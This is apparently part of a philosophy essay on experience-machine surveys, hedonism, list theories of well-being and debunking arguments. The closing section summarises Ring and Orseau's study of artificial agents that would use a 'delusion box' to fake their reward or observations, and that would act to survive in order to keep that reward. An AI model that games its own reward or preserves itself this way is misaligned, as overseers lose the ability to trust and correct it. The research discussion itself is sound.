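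More people accept the machine under other wordings. For his talk *Experience Machine Experiments*, Weijers (2018) asked 140 American adults what would be best for themselves, ignoring the effects on anyone else. He told them they had already tried the machine, that it was vastly more enjoyable than normal life, and that it was free of illness and disability. Of these adults, 42% accepted.

Some people who refuse have not accepted the terms of the story, which philosophers call imaginative resistance. For example, a student might worry that the machine will break down, although the story says it works perfectly. Weijers found signs of it in the reasons given by 34% of the people who refused in his study. Another 10% seemed to add things to the story, for instance by finding the machine scary or unnatural. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that "unnatural" is close to one of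 Nozick's own reasons and shouldn't count as an error.

These mistakes can't explain the result by themselves. Without both groups, about 37 students still refused, compared with 13 who accepted. But as Weijers points out, the reasons people write down may not be their actual reasons, so some of the 37 may have had the same worries without mentioning them.

Training in philosophy doesn't seem to help people imagine the story as written. In a 2018 study, Guido Löhr found imaginative mistakes in the answers of 46% of the philosophers who chose reality and 39% of the non-philosophers who did. One philosopher wrote of being unable to ignore "my husband and son", although the story sets such duties aside. Philosophers also answered different versions of the story inconsistently, and were only slightly more consistent than everyone else. So the 77% in the PhilPapers survey shouldn't count as an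 expert verdict, especially since many philosophers first read about the machine in a textbook that presented it as a refutation of hedonism.

Hindriks and Douven also replaced the machine with a pill that gives pleasant experiences, and acceptance rose from 29% to 53%. A pill is more familiar than a tank, and this one also changes how people feel without changing how they perceive the world, so they can keep their real friends and work. All they give up is having feelings that fit their situation. The result is therefore better evidence about Pearce's proposal to raise people's moods than about life in the tank.

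### Status quo bias

People may refuse the machine simply because they already have a life. This would be status quo bias, an irrational preference for keeping things as they are. *Intuitive Biases in Judgments about Thought Experiments* (Weijers, 2013) describes an experiment in which students who filled in a survey received either a mug or a chocolate bar at random. They could swap at no cost, but only about 10% did. If they had cared only about which item they liked better, about half should have swapped.

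Psychologists explain such results partly by people's tendency to weigh a loss about twice as heavily as an equal gain. Suppose a woman's life contains 50 units of pleasure and the machine offers 80. If she counts what she would lose at double its value, she weighs a loss of 100 against a gain of 80 and refuses, even if pleasure is all she cares about.

To test for the bias, a researcher can reverse the story so that people start in the machine. Adam Kolber suggested this in 1994, and De Brigard tried it on students in *If you like it, does it matter if it's real?* (2010). In his story, quoted in *A response to experience machine* (2022), someone tells the reader that they have been living by mistake in a machine meant for another person. The reader can return to real life, or stay and lose all memory of the conversation. De Brigard tested several descriptions of the real life. The Chronicle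 of Higher Education gives the results for the first three, and Weijers's 2014 article gives the last.

| What the reader learns about real life | Return to reality | Stay in the machine |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 54% | 46% |
| The reader is in a maximum security prison | 13% | 87% |
| The reader is a multimillionaire artist in Monaco | 50% | 50% |
| It is not at all like the life the reader has known | 41% | 59% |

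Summaries often give only the 13%, but this is the least informative figure, since people can value reality highly and still not want to spend their lives in prison. More surprisingly, half the students given the Monaco version turned down a life that was both real and luxurious, apparently because it wasn't theirs. De Brigard concluded that people's reaction to Nozick's machine is no evidence that they value contact with reality.

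That conclusion is too strong. Each version had only about 24 readers, so the 54% represents 13 people, and the figure for all similar students could easily be anywhere from 35% to 72%. The reversed story also doesn't remove status quo bias, which now favours staying in the machine. If people cared only about pleasure and familiarity, hardly anyone would leave a familiar life for an unknown one, but about half the students said they would. Some may have been curious or expected a better life, but an interest in reality would also explain their choice.

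Basil Smith has suggested another explanation, that people stayed because leaving the machine means losing everyone they know. He put a similar story to a more varied group in two countries, stressing that leaving would mean starting a new life, and 71% chose to stay. Wanting to keep one's friends isn't irrational. But in the reversed story the friends may not exist outside the machine, so someone who stays for their sake either doesn't mind this or hasn't realized it.

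In his 2018 talk, Weijers reported a test of how much relationships affect people's willingness to enter the machine. He asked 101 Americans to imagine that all their family and friends had already entered machines of their own and that they would never be in contact again. Acceptance rose from 42% to 68%, which suggests that much of people's reluctance to enter comes from not wanting to lose particular people.

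This helps a hedonist less than it seems to. Weijers told the first group that the machine would provide enhanced versions of all their favourite people, and asked them to consider only what was best for themselves. If they refused because the enhanced versions weren't their real relatives, they were valuing something outside their own experience. Even when participants had nobody left to stay for, 32% preferred reality.

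### Choosing for a stranger

In a 2014 article, Weijers tries to remove the bias instead of reversing it. In his scenario, a stranger called Boris learns that he has spent half his life in reality and half in an experience machine, without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine and nearly all his least enjoyable ones in reality. He must now choose reality or the machine for the rest of his life, and he won't remember choosing. The two options are equally familiar to Boris, and the reader has nothing to lose.

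Of about 80 students, 55% said the machine would be best for Boris. Weijers concludes that his story gives no strong evidence for or against the view that only experience matters to well-being. Support for the machine was about 40 percentage points higher than in Nozick's version, and in his talk Weijers broke down the increase. Removing distractions from the story added 16 points, choosing for a stranger added 12, and making both lives equally familiar added another 12. On these figures, status quo bias matters, but it explains less of the increase than the slogan "people just like what they have" implies.

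Rowland (2017) objects in *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine* that Boris's two lives aren't equally pleasant. Someone who values both pleasure and reality can choose the machine if it offers enough pleasure. Suppose she thinks living in reality is worth 20 units of pleasure. If a real life has 50 units of pleasure and a machine life has 100, she rates them at 70 and 100, so she recommends the machine even though she isn't a hedonist.

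De Brigard's figures fit this account, since many more students chose to stay in the machine when the alternative was prison than when it was Monaco. Weijers's 2018 survey of 140 people also fits it, because those who had felt depressed more often in the past week were more likely to accept the machine. But Weijers tested many traits without correcting for their number, so this result may be due to chance.

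The other 45% of the students are also a problem for hedonism. They said the real life would be best for Boris even though it was much less enjoyable, and neither familiarity nor fear of change gives them a reason to say so.

### Two lives that feel the same

If pleasure can outweigh reality, the obvious way to test whether reality matters is to keep pleasure constant. Roger Crisp, a philosopher sympathetic to hedonism, describes a person who writes a great novel, makes scientific discoveries, and is brave, witty and loving. Another person has exactly the same experiences in a machine. Hedonism implies that their lives are equally good for them, and Crisp admits that most of us will recoil from this. Eden Lin makes the same kind of comparison between Adam and Bill. Nobody has to imagine giving up their own life in these cases, so status quo bias has little effect on their judgments.

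In his 1989 text, Nozick asks whether we would want our children to have satisfying lives that depended on deceptions they never discovered. In his example, critics praise their art but laugh at it in private, their spouses have secret affairs, and their own children detest them. Few parents would call such a life wonderful just because it felt wonderful. Fear of technology can't explain that reaction, because the example involves no machine.

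Rowland turned the comparison into a survey. He rewrote the story of Boris so that half of Boris's best experiences had happened in real life and half in the machine, and he would be equally happy in either. Of the 81 people who answered online, 73 (90%) said Boris should choose the real life. Seven of the other eight had ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant.

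The survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist should say. Rowland argues that this made little difference, because when he asked people to explain their choices, only one of the 73 wrote that it didn't matter. People who thought so should also have split about evenly between the two boxes. Buscicchi (2021), in *The Nature, Value and Paradoxes of Pleasure*, still considers the missing option a damaging flaw. Its absence may have had some effect, since people who have to pick an answer and then justify it will usually find a reason.

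Buscicchi calls his main objection the freebie problem. Suppose a woman is 95% sure that only pleasure matters. If two lives are equally pleasant and one is also real, she should choose the real one, because there is a 5% chance that reality is worth something and she gives up no pleasure by choosing it. On this account, 90% of people would choose reality even if nearly all of them thought it was probably worthless.

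Because of the freebie problem, Rowland's survey can't measure how much people value reality. But the problem doesn't show that they value it only as a precaution, and most of Rowland's participants wrote that reality matters in itself. Peter Singer and Katarzyna de Lazari-Radek suggest another explanation: we may rate Crisp's first life higher because real discoveries help other people, which makes that life morally better. This is a fair worry about Crisp's version but less of a worry for Rowland's, because he told people to ignore everyone but Boris.

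In the two surveys about Boris, the share choosing reality was 90% when pleasure was equal and 45% when the machine offered much more. The samples and wording differed, but these results are what one would expect if most people value both pleasure and reality and are willing to trade one for the other.

### A real choice about a fake

*Red or Blue Pill?* (Arrieta and Bolte, 2023) tests whether people will give up money for reality, instead of only asking them whether reality matters. Participants choose for another participant, Alex, who will receive two books by the economists Paul Milgrom and Alvin Roth. The books contain either handwritten notes to Alex from Milgrom and Roth or fake notes, and nobody can tell which once he has them. Participants know that Alex prefers the real notes. He is also due a surprise bonus, and the researchers offer choices such as the real notes alone or the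 fake ones with $5 to find out how much of the bonus participants will give up so that he gets the real notes.

They ask this both for a case in which Alex will learn whether his notes are real and for one in which he won't. Someone who thinks only Alex's beliefs matter should pay for the real notes only if Alex will find out, since otherwise the fake notes would please him just as much and he could enjoy the money. Someone who thinks only the facts matter should pay the same in both cases.

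In Arrieta Zefferino's *What You Don't Know May Hurt You*, 42% of participants treated Alex's welfare as independent of his beliefs, 22% treated it as depending only on his beliefs, and 29% cared about both. So about seven in ten were willing to give Alex less money for the sake of a fact he would never discover.

This is better evidence than an answer about a tank, because the case involves no strange technology and no change of life, but it supports a narrower conclusion. Alex wanted the real notes, so participants may have been respecting his wishes instead of judging that genuine things are better for him. Some may also have felt that passing off a fake is dishonest, whether or not it harms him. The result fits desire theory, but a perfectionist would need to know what people would choose for someone who didn't care about the notes.

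### A machine with nothing in it but pleasure

All the machines described so far offer much more than pleasure. In *The Universal pure pleasure machine*, Inglis (2021) argues that they therefore fail to test hedonism, because people might enter them to pursue truth, beauty or philosophy. Even if most people favoured entering, that wouldn't show that they are open to hedonism.

In Inglis's own scenario, every sentient being uses a machine that gives a constant high, like that of heroin, but no virtual world. She asked participants at a Chinese university whether this is "a good future that we should desire to achieve", and 5.3% said yes.

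Her study comes closest of these to wireheading in the narrow sense. In the future it describes, ordinary citizens would live like the man in Niven's armchair. Her participants rejected that future by a much larger margin than Weijers's students rejected Nozick's machine, which suggests that an experience machine attracts people largely because of the content of the experiences. The comparison is rough, since the two groups lived in different countries and answered different questions.

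The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy warns that people may picture the machine as boring, or as disgusting because of the comparison with heroin. It adds that asking about everyone at once may lead people to judge what is moral rather than what is good for each user. Inglis, however, thought that including everyone would reduce moral bias, since no one outside the machine would need help.

Her question seems to be more about the world than about well-being. A participant could say no because this future contains no music or science, which would count against the planner but not against hedonism about well-being. The question also asks what we should try to achieve, and someone might think the future good but too risky to aim at.

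Status quo bias could matter here too, because the future Inglis describes would replace everything her participants have. A researcher could test this by describing a universe where everyone has always been on such a machine and asking whether to disconnect them so they can lead ordinary, less pleasant lives. Many people might hesitate, but the bias would have to be very strong to explain the whole result. If removing it and the other distractions raised acceptance by 40 points, as in Weijers's studies, still only about 45% would accept.

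### Does it matter whether a world is virtual?

In *Hedonism, the Experience Machine, and Virtual Reality*, Crisp also thinks Nozick's machine is a distraction, though he doubts that being in the real world matters at all. He imagines a machine that puts many people in one virtual world, where they make choices and have friendships with one another. Climbing a virtual Kilimanjaro there takes as much planning and skill as climbing the real one. Crisp says that if hedonism has a flaw, it is that it leaves out values such as friendship and achievement, which people could have in either world.

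De Brigard (2025), in *Reality Doesn't Matter*, returns to the reversed story and adds that people may refuse Nozick's machine because they dislike risk. He also points to virtual worlds such as Second Life, where users find meaning and fulfilment. These users are evidence that people can value a life that isn't physical. But they know the world is virtual, and the people they meet there are real people at other computers. Like Crisp's climbers, they give up mountains and weather without giving up company or believing anything false. Their example doesn't show that people would be content with invented friends they believed were real.

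### From what people prefer to what is good

In every version of the story that gives people a reason to choose reality, some choose it even though it means less pleasure, and usually many do. This is strong evidence that people care about more than their own pleasure, but weaker evidence about what is good for them, because hedonists can accept all the figures and explain them differently. Rawlette (2010), in *What do our intuitions about the experience machine really tell us about hedonism?*, gives a version of the reply that people get more pleasure by valuing other things for their own sake. Others trace these values to evolution.

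Desire theorists can also accept the figures and say that contact with reality is good only for people who want it. Nozick rejected this in 1989, writing that the connection to reality matters "whether or not we desire it", and that this is why we desire it. A survey of people who mostly do want contact with reality can't show whether Nozick or the desire theorists are right. The size of the majority can't show this either, and it may shrink as people spend more time in virtual worlds. Crisp reports that young people already find the distinction between real and virtual less important, and it would be odd if contact with reality became less good for everyone as a result.

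Hedonists can't dismiss such judgements altogether, though. Unless Sinhababu's appeal to introspection succeeds, their belief that pleasure is good is also just an ordinary conviction, and nearly as many people believe that someone who is happy but deceived is missing something.

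## Are truth, beauty and complexity arbitrary choices?

Critics who call truth, beauty and complexity arbitrary may mean that no principle explains why these things are good and others are not. They may instead mean that evolution and culture led people to value them for reasons unrelated to their worth, or that another kind of mind could be equally justified in valuing something else. These objections need separate answers, and each can also be raised against pleasure.

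### A list without a principle

Suppose a philosopher lists pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty as good for people, and a critic asks why fame, symmetry and owning a boat are not on the list. If the philosopher can answer only that those things aren't good, the list seems to be just what she happens to like. In *Explanatory perfectionism*, Prinzing compares appealing to such a list to explaining that a liquid boils at 100°C because it is water. That explanation is much less informative if nobody can say why water boils at that temperature. Similarly, learning that winning a race was good for a woman because it was an achievement doesn't help much if nobody can say why achievements are good.

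The critic can add that philosophers disagree about what belongs on the list. *A Fresh Start for the Objective-List Theory of Well-Being* (Fletcher, 2013) proposes achievement, friendship, happiness, pleasure, self-respect and virtue. *The Elements of Well-Being* (Hooker, 2015) lists pleasure, friendship, significant achievement, important knowledge and autonomy. *The Desirability of the Good* (Reichlin, 2025) lists friendship and other close relationships, knowledge, achievement, aesthetic experience, autonomy and health.

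Friendship and achievement are on all three lists, knowledge is on two, aesthetic experience is on one and complexity is on none. People who oppose wireheading in the name of complexity therefore get no help from these philosophers. (They can reply that complexity makes the world better instead of being good for anyone.)

Fletcher replies to the critic that hedonism is also a list, with one item on it. He distinguishes enumerative theories, which specify what is good for people, from explanatory theories, which say why it is good. The Ten Commandments, for example, list wrong actions, while the theory that actions are wrong because God forbids them explains why they are wrong. Desire theorists explain that things are good for a person because she desires them, but hedonists and objective list theorists only list what is good.

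Although pleasure depends on a person's own attitudes, hedonism still implies that something can be good for a person who doesn't want it. Fletcher imagines an ascetic who avoids pleasure because he fears it will corrupt his soul. If he feels some anyway, a hedonist has to say that it is good for him. A philosopher who thought that only knowledge was good would likewise have to say that gaining knowledge is good for an unwilling student.

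It is unclear what a hedonist can say, beyond repeating the claim, when asked why only pleasure is good. A desire theorist has the same problem explaining why getting what we want is good for us. Fletcher concludes that "all explanation stops somewhere", so it is no objection to a longer list of goods that its defender must also stop explaining at some point.

Prinzing thinks Fletcher has drawn the distinction in the wrong place, because hedonists do explain some things. They can say, for instance, that a holiday was good for someone because it was pleasant. But a list theorist can also say that a visit was good for someone because it was an act of friendship, so the correction gives hedonists no advantage.

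### One item or four

A list with one good isn't necessarily less arbitrary than a list with four. Its author has fewer items to defend, but she also has to defend leaving out the other three. Suppose she thinks that pleasure, knowledge, friendship and beauty each have a 90% chance of being good in themselves, and that these chances are independent. Then she should think there is about a 66% chance that all four are good, and less than a 0.1% chance that only pleasure is. If she instead gives pleasure a 90% chance and each of the others 10%, the two results are reversed. The shorter list is more likely to be right only if she already has reason to doubt the other goods.

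Hedonists sometimes ask what all the goods on a longer list have in common. Rice (2013), in *Defending the Objective List Theory of Well-Being*, argues that they need not share any underlying feature, and that there is no conceptual reason to prefer a theory with one basic good to one with several. In a passage that Reichlin quotes, he says that asking for a common feature "begs the question against pluralistic theories", because pluralists hold that there are several separate goods. Similarly, physicists would like to find one law behind gravity and electromagnetism, but the fact that they haven't yet found it is no reason to believe in gravity alone.

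Physicists can measure both forces, but a list theorist needs some way to tell a real good from a personal preference. Hooker imagines two lives that are as alike as possible, except that one contains more of the thing in question. If that life is no better for the person living it, the thing is not a basic good. If it is better, we still have to check that nothing else explains the difference. Hooker argues that pleasure and success don't fully explain why a well-informed life is better, because important knowledge sometimes reduces pleasure and harms friendships, and people can come across it by chance, in which case it isn't an achievement.

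Fletcher uses a similar test but leaves knowledge off his list. He suggests that when knowledge seems good for someone, she has in fact achieved an intellectual goal or exercised an intellectual virtue. But the widow who found her husband's letters wasn't looking for them, so if learning the truth about her marriage was in any way good for her, Fletcher has to explain this by something other than achievement.

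When comparing lives gives no clear answer, Hooker asks whether we feel sorry for people who lack the proposed good. We feel sorry for people without pleasure, friends, autonomy, achievement or important knowledge, but he thinks we don't feel sorry for people merely because they live immorally. He tentatively concludes that living morally is not a separate part of well-being. Complexity also does badly on this test. We may pity a man whose days are all the same, but mainly because we assume he is bored, and few people pity a contented monk for his simple life.

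### Reichlin's five conditions

Reichlin worries that these tests rely too much on intuition. He thinks all the items on the list share a feature, desirability, which he defines by five conditions.

1. Most people want it most of the time.
2. Most people who get it welcome it, even if they did not want it before.
3. The satisfaction it gives is lasting.
4. People who have it without noticing its benefit can come to appreciate it.
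5. People miss it deeply when they lose it, even if they paid it little attention before.

Reichlin treats people's desire for something as evidence that it is good for them, but denies that the desire makes it good. Many people want revenge, for example, but his five conditions rule it out because the satisfaction soon fades. Health meets all five, although healthy people seldom think about it. He even doubts that pleasure as such qualifies, because most pleasures don't last.

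However, a perfected wire would nearly meet the conditions. People who had one would welcome it, their satisfaction would last, and they would miss it terribly if someone took it away. It fails because most people don't want it, and that could change. The conditions also don't distinguish friendship from a perfect imitation of it. The woman in the tank gets lasting satisfaction from her invented friends and would be desolate if they vanished.

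The idea of desirability doesn't settle the matter by itself either. Reichlin takes it from Sidgwick, who defined a person's good as what he would desire if his desires were in harmony with reason. Sidgwick concluded that only happiness fits this definition.

Reichlin could exclude the tank by appealing to human nature. He says that contact with reality is good for us because we are intelligent animals, and friendship because we are social ones. He wants to avoid perfectionists' bolder claims, but Prinzing thinks the list needs a perfectionist principle. On Prinzing's view, health is good for us because we are organisms, happiness because we are emotional beings, success because we are agents, and company because we are social.

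This is a real principle, but it can support more than one list. Prinzing points out that a hedonist can use it too, by saying that a person is fundamentally a subject of experience, and that doing well as one means having good experiences. The dispute is then about what people fundamentally are. The principle also may not rule out wireheading. If what is good for wolves and redwoods depends on the nature of each, as Prinzing thinks, then what is good for the planner's stimulated minds depends on theirs. The planner designed them to feel stimulation and do nothing else, so by this standard they may be flourishing.

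Hedonists and list theorists both end with a claim about what is good that they can't explain further. A critic who accepts this from hedonists has no ground for rejecting the longer lists as arbitrary, but can still ask whether the judgements behind those lists are reliable.

### Street's dilemma

Street (2006), in *A Darwinian Dilemma for Realist Theories of Value*, argues that if realism is true, our judgements about value are not reliable. She uses "realism" to mean the view that some things are good or bad independently of all our attitudes about value.

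1. Natural selection has had an enormous influence on what people value.
2. If realism is true, this influence either has no relation to the truth about value or has led us towards it.
3. If it has no relation to the truth, most of our beliefs about value are probably mistaken, unless there has been an incredible coincidence.
4. There is a better scientific explanation of what we value than that selection led us towards the truth.
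5. So realists must either accept that most of our beliefs about value are probably mistaken or rely on a poor scientific explanation.

In support of step 1, Street points out that a creature that saw the danger of an action as a reason to do it would soon run off a cliff. People in very different cultures think that they should protect their own lives, help those who help them, and do more for their own children than for strangers, as one would expect if natural selection had shaped their judgements. If we had evolved more like lions, men might often feel that they had reason to kill another man's children. Street thinks that selection worked on simple feelings that some actions are called for, rather than on whole moral principles, and that those feelings have influenced what people believe on reflection.

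For step 3, Street compares us to someone who sets out for Bermuda but lets the wind and tides steer the boat, and so could arrive only by luck. She argues that if selection has distorted all our value judgements, careful thought won't bring us closer to the truth, because we can only test those judgements against one another.

Step 4 does not apply to beliefs about ordinary facts. We can't explain why noticing fires and predators helped our ancestors without mentioning that there were fires and predators. But children who receive care are more likely to survive, and that is enough to explain why caring for their children helped them. Saying that this care is also truly good adds nothing to the explanation. Some realists dispute step 4. *Rescuing Tracking Theories of Morality* (Artiga, 2015) argues that the three main objections to the idea that our moral attitudes track moral facts are all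 flawed.

The argument extends easily to truth and beauty. Curiosity plausibly helped our ancestors find food and avoid danger, and a liking for green landscapes with water may have helped them choose where to live. Schools and museums presumably account for much of the remaining influence on these values. Street says that any cause with a large enough influence on our values would raise the same problem, so appealing to culture instead of evolution would not help a realist.

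Street rejects realism and holds that what is good depends on what we value. She doesn't conclude that nothing is good. Kahane (2014) explains in *Evolution and Impartiality* that an argument of this kind can only take away someone's justification for believing that truth or beauty is good. It can't show that either is worthless. He imagines cult members who argue about what makes their leader great, then discover that they admire him only because someone brainwashed them. The leader may still be great, but they no longer have any reason to think so.

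### Can hedonists spare pleasure?

Hedonists want to use this kind of argument against other values without losing their own. The best-known attempt to debunk some moral beliefs and keep others is *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason* (de Lazari-Radek and Singer, 2012). They argue that natural selection explains why people favour themselves and their relatives, but not why anyone would believe that each person's good matters equally. They think we grasp that principle by reason, a general ability that evolved because it is useful in many ways.

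The principle of equal concern does not specify what is good for anyone. According to the *Summary of The Point of View of the Universe*, de Lazari-Radek and Singer's 2014 book takes up that question separately, in chapters on desire theories, perfectionism and hedonism. They can defend hedonism and explain away competing values only if the belief that pleasure is good survives the argument they use against partiality.

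Kahane thinks the belief that pleasure is good is one of the least likely to survive evolutionary debunking. As Street says, a creature that relished the feeling of its bones breaking would leave few descendants. Kahane considers our beliefs about pleasure and pain perhaps the easiest of all to explain by evolution, and the belief that it is good to get what we want fairly close behind. He places two beliefs at the other extreme: that a good life consists in ascetic contemplation of deep philosophical truths, and that it consists in celibate communion with God. If a belief loses its support whenever selection can explain it, the belief that contemplating truth is good may be safer than the belief that pleasure is.

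Kahane doesn't recommend that conclusion. He notes that the stranger ideals may have unreliable causes of their own, such as their usefulness to a society. He also expects de Lazari-Radek and Singer to insist that suffering must be bad, whatever the argument implies. But they would then be trusting a strong intuition over an argument, which Singer has criticised others for doing.

Hedonists could say that reason confirms that pleasure is good, even though natural selection had already inclined us to believe it. But many people say that reason also confirms that knowledge is good, or that they owe more to their own children than to strangers. If those people are mistaking an evolved inclination for reason, hedonists may be too.

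Kahane discusses another reply, from Knut Skarsaune. If pain really is bad, then natural selection gave us a true belief by making us hate it, even though the belief was useful for reasons unrelated to its truth. This reply assumes that pain is bad. Someone who assumes that knowledge is good can argue the same way, saying that selection made us curious and that what curious people value really is valuable.

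Hedonists can also appeal to introspection, as Sinhababu does. Natural selection explains why burns hurt, but someone who is burned can perhaps tell from the pain itself that it is bad, without relying on an inherited belief. This is the right kind of reply because it applies to pleasure and pain but not to most rival values. Carlsmith's objection that feeling good is different from being good still applies.

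Katz (2008) thinks science might weaken or strengthen the case for pleasure. Researchers might find that our judgements about pleasure are a recent adaptation for making up shared stories that help people cooperate, or that these judgements respond to something deep in our psychology and biology. The second finding would be good evidence that people are right about what they feel, but it would not show that pleasure is the only thing worth having.

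Street also makes an argument about pain, which she says works for pleasure too. Suppose a drug makes a man with a broken leg enjoy the sensation in it. He still has good reason to let the leg heal, because he needs to walk. If the sensation is still a pain, Street finds it implausible that he has any reason to stop it for its own sake. If it is no longer a pain, that must be because a sensation counts as pain only if the person who feels it is averse to it. The badness of pain then depends on an attitude, which realists deny.

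A realist can answer that pain may depend on a person's aversion without depending on her opinions. A Stoic may sincerely believe that pain is not bad, but it still hurts him, and it may be bad for him whatever he believes. This reply seems reasonable for a hedonist, but it would not set pleasure apart from every other good. Fletcher points out that friendship also consists partly of attitudes, such as affection. He chose every item on his list to involve attitudes of this kind, which are absent from beauty that nobody sees.

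Roger Crisp (2025) returns to de Lazari-Radek and Singer's argument in a paper also called *The objectivity of ethics and the unity of practical reason*. He doubts that evolution favours their principle over egoism, since selection would tend to produce concern for oneself and one's relatives, which is neither pure selfishness nor pure impartiality. But he thinks it is undeniable that we have some reason to produce happiness. If two actions involve the same injustice and differ only in how much happiness they produce, he argues, choosing the one that produces less would waste something valuable for no reason.

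Crisp's test makes it hard to deny that happiness is good, other things equal. But other goods can pass a similar test. In Rowland's survey, 90% of people chose a real life over an equally pleasant one in a machine. Many of them would presumably say that choosing the machine wastes something valuable for no reason.

### The pebble-sorters

Even if humans could trust their own values, other minds might have different ones. In *Sorting Pebbles Into Correct Heaps* (2008), Yudkowsky imagines a species that cares above all about sorting pebbles into heaps of the correct size. They agree that a heap of 7 is correct and a heap of 8 is not, but they argue about larger ones. They can't say what makes a heap correct, though the reader can see that the correct sizes are prime numbers. If evolution could have made us care about prime heaps instead of truth and friendship, our values may seem no better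 than theirs.

Yudkowsky replies in *The Bedrock of Morality: Arbitrary?*, an essay from the same year. He argues that humans and pebble-sorters are asking different questions. Humans who ask what is right are asking about such things as life, happiness and freedom, while pebble-sorters who ask which heaps are correct are asking which contain a prime number of pebbles. A pebble-sorter could learn that it is right to save a drowning child and still not care about what is right. Anyone who asks whether human values are *better* than pebble-sorting has to use some standard, and what humans mean by "better" already includes human values.

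This explains why the existence of pebble-sorters needn't make anyone give up friendship. But a pebble-sorting philosopher could write the same essay in defense of sorting pebbles and find it just as reassuring. The argument is also of little use against a human hedonist. If he and Yudkowsky mean the same thing by "good", they can't both be right, and Yudkowsky needs another argument to show that the hedonist is wrong. If they mean different things, each may be right about his own question, and Yudkowsky can't say that the hedonist has made a mistake about value.

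Moral realists would say that the pebble-sorters are wrong if they think that prime heaps are worth making for their own sake. If that is true, and if truth and beauty really are good, valuing them is no more arbitrary than believing that the earth is round. But the pebble-sorters may be just as confident as we are, and the realist faces Street's dilemma again, having to explain why evolution led us to the right values and them to the wrong ones.

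Constructivists think that truths about value depend on the values people already have. In the version Street uses as an example, someone has a reason to do something if she would judge that she does after testing all her values against one another. A pebble-sorter therefore has a real reason to build heaps of 13. She can still make mistakes. If she admires a heap of 91 and then finds that it divides into 7 heaps of 13, she has reason by her own standards to break it up. Similarly, a scientist tempted by the pill that gives the joy of discovery may find that taking it conflicts with nearly everything else she cares about. Truth is then not an arbitrary value *for her*. But if a mind values only stimulation, and still does on reflection, a constructivist can't say that it is mistaken.

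Expressivists think that calling something good expresses an attitude, such as approval, rather than describing a fact. Simon Blackburn and Allan Gibbard have developed versions of this view. An expressivist who cares about truth can say that it would matter even if nobody cared about it, because she is expressing her attitude to that situation too. She can also reject the claim that pebble-sorters value heaps "with equal right", since that is another value judgement and she doesn't share it. But a hedonist can express the opposite attitude just as sincerely. To persuade him, she has to find something he already cares about and show that it commits him to caring about truth.

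Hedonists may think pleasure is less arbitrary, because any mind that feels it has a reason to welcome it, while only pebble-sorters welcome prime heaps. If pebble-sorters enjoy their work, a hedonist will count their enjoyment. But Fletcher's ascetic feels pleasure and doesn't want it, and Chalmers's Vulcans never feel any. Truth also has a claim to universality, because Vulcans and pebble-sorters both need true beliefs to get what they want, although they may value those beliefs only as a means.

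### Who sets the weights, and whose beauty counts?

People who agree on a list of goods still have to decide how much each one matters. Fletcher leaves this open. One might hold that all his goods count equally, or that a life without some of them can't be good however much it has of the others. Such choices can look more arbitrary than the list, and in practice they may matter more.

Hooker reduces the problem by arguing that each kind of good benefits a person less the more of it she has. Suppose the first unit of any good is worth 10, and each further unit is worth half as much as the one before. A woman with three units of pleasure and no friends would gain 1.25 from a fourth unit of pleasure and 10 from a first friendship. Even if she has overestimated the value of friendship fivefold, and it is really worth 2, she should still choose the friend. Rough weights are therefore often good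 enough for deciding how to live.

They are less help to the planner. She can create a hundred stimulated minds and give each a first unit of pleasure, for a total value of 1,000. If the ten ordinary people each have one unit each of pleasure, knowledge, friendship and achievement, their total is only 400. To get a different result, the planner would have to give the other goods much larger weights or adopt a rule against simply adding up lives, and she would need a reason for either choice.

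Hooker asks whether judgements of beauty are matters of taste, like judgements about food. If one person finds pears delicious and another doesn't, neither is mistaken. Suppose a committee fills a new city with Gothic churches, but its future residents turn out to prefer neon signs. If beauty is a matter of taste, the residents gain nothing from the churches except whatever pleasure or company they find in them, and they would be better off with the signs. If there are facts about what is beautiful, the residents may be missing something, but Hooker would then count appreciating beauty as a kind of important knowledge, so it isn't a separate item on his list in either case.

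Even if the committee was right, it would not be entitled to force its taste on the residents. Fletcher notes that the fact that something would be good for you doesn't by itself entitle other people to impose it on you. Reichlin adds that people can reasonably give the same goods different priorities, and that a life can go well with very little of one of them. Many decisions about how to weigh these goods can therefore be left to the people they affect. But the planner is deciding who will exist, and she can't ask people who don't exist yet whether they want to be painters or stimulated minds.

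Hedonists don't have to choose between standards of beauty, because they value beauty only as far as someone enjoys it. But they still have to decide how much pleasure makes up for a given amount of pain. Giving knowledge and friendship no weight of their own is also a choice, and it needs as much defence as any other weighting.

To defend that choice, hedonists need an argument that protects pleasure, but not knowledge or friendship, from Street's dilemma. The appeal to direct experience is the most promising, but it would have to show that pleasure is the only good, and so far it has not clearly shown even that pleasure is good in the sense that matters. Their opponents need to defend their judgements about particular lives against the same dilemma, or find an account of value that doesn't require them to. Those who value beauty must also show that it is more than a source of pleasure or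 an object of knowledge, and those who value complexity must show that it is good at all. Crisp now thinks that philosophers should suspend judgement about who is right when they find that equally capable colleagues disagree with them, which applies to hedonists as much as to those who think there are several goods.

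## Do other values escape the wireheading problem?

Even if hedonism is wrong and truth, beauty and complexity are good, someone who holds these values may still wirehead if she pursues a sign of what she values instead of the thing itself. For example, a pill that gives the joy of discovery would satisfy her if she wants to feel that she understands physics, but not if she wants to understand it.

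### The delusion box

In *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents* (2011), Ring and Orseau asked which kinds of artificial agent would fool themselves if they could. They imagined four agents with unlimited computing power and gave each one a "delusion box" that let it replace its observations of the world with anything it liked. They argued that three of the four would use the box.

The first agent wants reward, which is part of what it observes, so it programs the box to report the maximum reward of 1 forever. It doesn't have to be certain that the box exists. If it expects an average reward of 0.5 without the box, it will start using the box by the time it is two-thirds sure. The second agent wants to observe that it has reached a goal, and it can get that observation sooner from the box than by working toward the goal. The third wants to predict its next observation correctly, so it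 uses the box to feed itself a sequence that is simple enough to predict without error.

The fourth agent wants knowledge, meaning observations that rule out as many theories about the world as possible. The box returns only what the agent has put into it, so the agent would learn nothing from using it all the time. Ring and Orseau concluded that an agent of this kind may be the best design for a general artificial intelligence.

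None of these agents needs to feel pleasure to be tempted by the box, so the problem isn't limited to hedonists. The predictor should worry people who value truth, because it knows nothing about the world outside the box even though all its beliefs about its next observation are true. If truth is just a high proportion of correct beliefs, an agent can get it by limiting itself to beliefs that are very easy to get right.

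An artificial wirehead might look after itself well, unlike Niven's Jennison, who starved in his armchair. The reward-seeker can fake its reward and still receive accurate information about everything else. Ring and Orseau argued that if the world could also damage its program, the agent would behave as if its only aim were to survive, because it would only need to survive to keep its reward at 1.

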